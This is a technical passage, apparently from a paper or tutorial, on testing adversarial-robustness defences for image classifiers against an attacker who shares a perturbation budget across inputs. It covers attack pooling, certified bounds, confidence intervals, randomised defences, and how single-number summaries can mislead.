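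Schuchardt and colleagues measured the fifty-fold gain on Citeseer against a baseline that gives every node the whole total, while the usual comparison for images gives every input only the average. The gain therefore doesn't show that sharing a budget weakens attacks on images. The knapsack is also exact for images, because changing one photograph doesn't affect how another is classified. In a graph, an edge change can affect many nodes, so the most efficient combination may not start with the node that is easiest to flip on its own.

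## How to test a defence against a strategic attacker

Since an attack limits a classifier's accuracy from above and a certificate limits it from below, a test against a strategic attacker should produce two curves, with the true budget curve somewhere between them. The tester can get them in five steps:

1. State the norm, the order p of the budget, any cap on single perturbations, and the range of budgets that matter.
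2. Run several minimum-norm attacks on every correctly classified test image, including at least one designed for this defence. For each image, keep the shortest perturbation that any of them found.
3. Sort these distances and compute the accuracy that the threshold attack leaves at each budget.
4. Compute a certified curve for the same budgets.
5. Report both curves, the gap between them and the sampling error.

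The stored distances are enough to compute the curve for another order or cap, without new searches.

### Stating what the defence claims

Carlini and colleagues ask that every defence state a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, either no experiment or any experiment could contradict the defence's claims. For a shared budget, the threat model has to include the order p, because limiting the perturbation of every image to 8/255 is different from limiting the mean perturbation to 8/255.

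They also hold attackers to the stated threat model. If a defence is claimed to resist ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.5, a successful attack with a perturbation of 2 doesn't refute the claim. Similarly, low accuracy under an average budget doesn't refute a claim that covers only a uniform budget, though prospective users can still learn from it where the protection ends.

### Several searches per image

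Relying on one search is a considerable risk. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward combined. They took the smallest distance that any attack found for each image, and scored every attack by how close it came to those distances.

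No attack matched the pool everywhere. On CIFAR-10, the best scores were 97.6 per cent for ℓ∞ perturbations and 92.9 per cent for ℓ2. These sound close to perfect, but the scale is generous. Let m be the mean pooled distance over the correctly classified images, m̂ the mean for the attack being scored, and R the largest pooled distance. If any longer distance counts as R, the score on one network is

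$$\frac{R-\hat m}{R-m}.$$

When m is a quarter of R, a score of 92.9 per cent means that the attack's distances are about 21 per cent too long on average. The score does not show whether the excess is in distant images or in those near the boundary, which a strategic attacker would choose.

The choice of software can matter more than the choice of attack. For ℓ1 perturbations (the sum of the absolute changes) on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9 per cent and the version in IBM's toolbox about 26. The IBM version made five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowed passes before it could try smaller perturbations. For ℓ∞ perturbations on ImageNet, the original APGD scored 39.1 per cent and a version in another library, which used a different loss function by default, scored 97.

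A tester can catch the worst failures of an attack by running it with no limit on perturbation size. It should then succeed on every image, because it could replace the image with a picture of something else. One library's version of the Brendel-Bethge attack succeeded on only 38 per cent of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ2. A tester who used only that attack, and left the images unchanged where it failed, would report an accuracy of at least 62 per cent however large the budget.

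The pool can also include attacks that weren't designed to find small perturbations. Cinà and colleagues turned fixed-limit attacks into minimum-norm ones by searching, for each image, for the smallest limit at which the attack still succeeds. With this search, APGD ranked at or near the top for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The team also kept the best perturbation found at any point in a run, because many implementations return only the last one.

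### An attack designed for the defence

Even a large pool of attacks can fail as a whole if they all rely on the same information. All the attacks that Cinà and colleagues compared follow gradients, so a defence that makes the gradients useless could make them all fail. Carlini and colleagues call this gradient masking. It stops the search without removing the misclassified inputs nearby, and attackers have got around it by using a different loss function or by querying the classifier and learning from its outputs. The pool should therefore include a search that doesn't use the network's own gradients.

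For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues think it is not enough to run existing attacks, even the strongest ones, with default settings, because researchers tuned those attacks against older defences. They want the tester to ask why existing attacks might work badly against the new defence, and then to build an attack that avoids the problem. Kumar and colleagues used default settings, but this was less of a concern because they attacked an undefended classifier.

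Random perturbations can't replace a search. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure.

### From distances to two curves

The table applies these steps to the ten inputs from earlier. Suppose the tester can certify half of each true distance and runs two searches, each of which overestimates some distances and fails on some inputs. The last row gives the accuracy calculated from each column using the threshold rule, at an average budget of 0.25, when the attacker may randomise on the last input.

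| True distance | Search 1 | Search 2 | Shorter of the two | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | failed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 1.2 | 1.3 | failed | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | failed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
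| **Accuracy: 30%** | **37.7%** | **35%** | **31%** | **13.5%** |

Pooling the two searches image by image gives 31 per cent, whereas reporting only the stronger one would give 35 per cent.

The tester can't see the first column, so can conclude only that the accuracy lies between 13.5 and 31 per cent. The loose certificate accounts for 16.5 points of that gap and the searches for one point, but the tester can't work out this split from the gap alone. The tester can learn more from individual images. If an image's certified distance nearly equals the distance found, searching that image further is pointless. If the two are far apart, a longer search or a better certificate might help.

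The two curves also provide a standard for comparing defences. At a given budget, one defence is provably stronger than another only if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack. Comparing two attack curves gives weaker evidence, because the defence with the higher curve may just make successful perturbations harder to find.

### Which way each error points

Most mistakes in a test make the defence look stronger than it is, but a few have the opposite effect:

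| Source of error | Effect on the reported figure |
|---|---|
| The search misses the nearest error | Accuracy under attack too high |
| The search fails and the image stays unchanged | Accuracy under attack too high |
| The software returns the last perturbation instead of the shortest | Accuracy under attack too high |
| The tester divides the budget badly | Accuracy under attack too high |
| Perturbed pixels fall outside the permitted range | Accuracy under attack too low |
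| The tester chooses and scores an attack on the same noise draws | Accuracy under attack too low |
| The certificate is loose | Certified accuracy too low |
| The test set is only a sample | Either figure too high or too low |

Overestimating the distance to an adversarial example doesn't change the result of a uniform test if the estimate is still within ε, but it wastes part of an average budget, as happened with AutoAttack.

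When the search finds no perturbation that flips an image's classification, the tester should record the distance for that image as infinite and report the number of such failures. Dropping these images from the test set would make the defence look weaker, because the remaining images are easier to flip. Recording the perturbation size at which the search stopped would be worse, because it would count an error that nobody has found.

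### Confidence intervals for the whole curve

A test set of N images gives the curve for those images only. To generalise to the population they came from, the tester needs a margin for sampling error. One margin can cover the entire curve.

Let F(s) be the share of all images in the population for which the search would find an error at distance s or less, and let F̂(s) be the share in the test set. If the images are independent draws and the search treats each one separately, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − α,

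$$|\hat F(s)-F(s)|\ \le\ \delta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2N}}\qquad\text{for every } s.$$

The price formula carries this margin over to the budget curve. The error rate at budget ε is the lowest value, over all prices t, of

$$\varepsilon t+\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,1-t\,r\}\big]=\varepsilon t+t\int_0^{1/t}F(s)\,ds.$$

The last term is the average of F between 0 and 1/t. If F changes by at most δ everywhere, its average changes by at most δ, and so does the minimum over t. So the error rate is within δ of the measured one at every budget simultaneously. The same δ also works with a cap, and it works for every order p because raising distances to a power doesn't change their ranking.

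With 95 per cent confidence, δ is 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 images, 1.9 for 5,000 and 4.3 for 1,000. The interval is narrower for a single budget chosen in advance. If γ is the attack threshold at that budget, the standard error of the error rate is approximately the standard deviation of max{0, 1 − r/γ} divided by √N. With distances spread evenly between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.02 and 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.24 points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about half a point either way.

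These margins cover only the sampling error from running the same search on fresh images. They don't account for what a better search would find. The certified curve needs its own margin, which is the same δ if each image has a certified distance. A tester who adds 1.4 points to the attack curve and subtracts 1.4 from the certified one can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true curve for the population lies between them. For a classifier that predicts from one noisy copy, the margin that Kumar and colleagues put on clean accuracy shifts the whole certified curve by the same amount.

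To keep the margins valid, the tester should tune the attacks on different images from those used for the final figures.

### Testing a randomised defence

A defence may keep its next noise draw secret. Carlini and colleagues accept randomness as long as the defender draws it afresh for each prediction and the attacker knows its distribution. They reject adding a single fixed random vector to the network's output, because an attacker could work it out by comparing the observed output with the expected one. The tester should therefore attack the noisy classifier knowing the exact noise level but not the next draw.

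Testing a defence that uses random noise requires three separate sets of noise draws. The attack averages its gradients over the first set, since a direction that works for one noisy copy may fail for another. The tester uses the second set to estimate G(e), the increase in the probability of error at each perturbation size e, and the third to compute the final accuracy.

Reusing the second set for the final score can inflate the measured error rate. Suppose an image has an error probability of one half, and none of 16 perturbation sizes changes it. With 100 draws per size, each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest of 16 independent estimates will be about 9 points too high on average, so the tester would record that gain from an attack that has no effect. Fresh draws remove this false gain but don't recover the budget wasted on the image, so the attack is still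 somewhat weaker than it could be.

To divide the budget, the tester can use the earlier rule, which gives each image the perturbation size e that maximises G(e) − λe, and lower λ until the mean perturbation reaches the budget. If the mean overshoots because many images' perturbations change size at the same λ, the linear program of Le and colleagues can divide the remaining budget.

### How a test at one radius reverses a ranking

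Suppose every input of classifier A lies at distance 0.55, while classifier B has 20 per cent of its inputs at distance 0.4 and 80 per cent at distance 3. A uniform test at ε = 0.5 gives A an accuracy of 100 per cent and B an accuracy of 80 per cent, because the attacker can flip only B's inputs at distance 0.4.

With an average budget of 0.5, the attacker can flip 0.5/0.55 = 90.9 per cent of A's inputs, which leaves an accuracy of 9.1 per cent. Flipping the nearer 20 per cent of B's inputs uses 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 of the budget. The remaining 0.42 is enough to flip another 14 per cent at distance 3, which leaves an accuracy of 66 per cent.

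| | Uniform, 0.5 | Uniform, 0.6 | Order 2, 0.5 | Average, 0.5 | Average, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 17.4% | 9.1% | 81.8% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 77.6% | 66% | 79.3% |

At ε = 0.5, the reversal holds for every order from 1 to about 17, and A comes out ahead only at higher orders. A is also slightly better when the average budget is below about 0.117, because B's weak inputs can be attacked with smaller perturbations than any of A's.

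Defence A looks tuned to pass a test at 0.5, since training against a uniform limit gives no reward for moving inputs well beyond it. Uniform tests at several radii would also reveal the weakness, because A's accuracy drops from 100 per cent to zero between 0.5 and 0.6. A test at one radius can't distinguish inputs just outside it from inputs far outside it, although much smaller perturbations are enough to flip the nearer ones.

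### Rankings of trained networks

Such reversals are rare among the accuracies that Le and colleagues list for each network under all three budgets. The four CIFAR-100 networks rank in the same order under the uniform and the average budget, and so do the four ImageNet networks. Five of the six large CIFAR-10 networks keep the same order under all three budgets, while the one by Xu and colleagues rises from last to second both under the average budget and at order 2. This fits the earlier finding that the distances of most of these networks seem fairly evenly spread, unlike those of classifier A.

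Whether the one reversal is real depends on the searches. Three of the six networks, by Xu, Cui and Wang, share the same architecture. The table shows by how many points the Xu network's accuracy exceeds that of the better of the other two, with each search in turn:

| Search | Uniform budget | Order 2 | Average budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues' search | +2.0 | +5.6 | +5.6 |
| MM | −2.0 | +3.7 | +3.9 |
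| W-PGD | +0.7 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| APGD-CE | −3.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| APGD-DLR | +0.2 | +1.5 | +2.1 |

At orders 2 and 1, the Xu network ranks first in all five searches. Under the uniform budget, the ranking depends on the search. The lowest accuracy found for each network is then the best estimate, because every error a search finds is real. MM gave the lowest accuracy for all three networks, and the Xu network ranks last in its results.

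Three of the five searches rank the Xu network first under the uniform budget when it should be last, so they may also overstate its accuracy under the average budget. MM and APGD-CE provide better evidence for a real reversal. Both rank the network last under the uniform budget but first under the average one, by 3.9 and 1.6 points respectively. However, a search that finds errors within 8/255 may still overestimate the distance to the nearest one, and neither search gave the lowest accuracy for this network under the average budget. A pooled search would probably narrow the lead, and only certificates could prove that the network leads at all.

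### What single-number summaries hide

Researchers usually report accuracy at one radius, the median distance or the mean distance. Comparing four classifiers shows what each measure leaves out. A and B are described above. C has 45 per cent of its inputs at distance 0.05 and the rest at 3, and D has 90 per cent at 0.2 and the rest at 23.

| | Accuracy, uniform 0.5 | Median distance | Mean distance | Accuracy, average 0.5 | Area under budget curve |
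|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 9.1% | 0.28 |
| B | 80% | 3 | 2.48 | 66% | 1.03 |
| C | 55% | 3 | 1.67 | 39.1% | 0.47 |
| D | 10% | 0.2 | 2.48 | 8.6% | 0.21 |

B and C have the same median, although C has more than twice as many weak inputs and C's are eight times closer to an error than B's. The median is the distance of the middle input, so it doesn't depend on how close the nearer half lies. B and D have the same mean because a few very distant inputs offset D's many weak ones.

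Cinà and colleagues criticise the median and the success rate at one radius because neither shows whether an attack keeps succeeding at larger sizes. They use the area under the curve of accuracy against the uniform limit instead. Taken over all limits, however, this area is the mean distance again:

$$\int_0^\infty \Pr(r>s)\,ds=\mathbb{E}[r].$$

This measure works for comparing attacks on the same network, which is its intended use, but it has the same weakness as the mean when used to evaluate a defence.

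The area under the budget curve gives more weight to the inputs that a strategic attacker would choose. Raising the threshold past distance γ uses γ dF(γ) of the budget, and the accuracy at that point is 1 − F(γ), so for continuously spread distances the area is

$$\int_0^\infty \gamma\,\big(1-F(\gamma)\big)\,dF(\gamma)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min(r,r')\big],$$

where r and r′ are the distances of two inputs drawn independently. The right-hand side also holds when many inputs share the same distance, provided that the attacker may flip any fraction of them. A few very distant inputs hardly affect it, since both draws would have to be distant to give a large minimum. In the table, it ranks the four classifiers in the same order as their accuracy at an average budget of 0.5. It would still mislead a defender who expects an average budget of 0.1, at which A is more accurate than B despite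 having about a quarter of the area.
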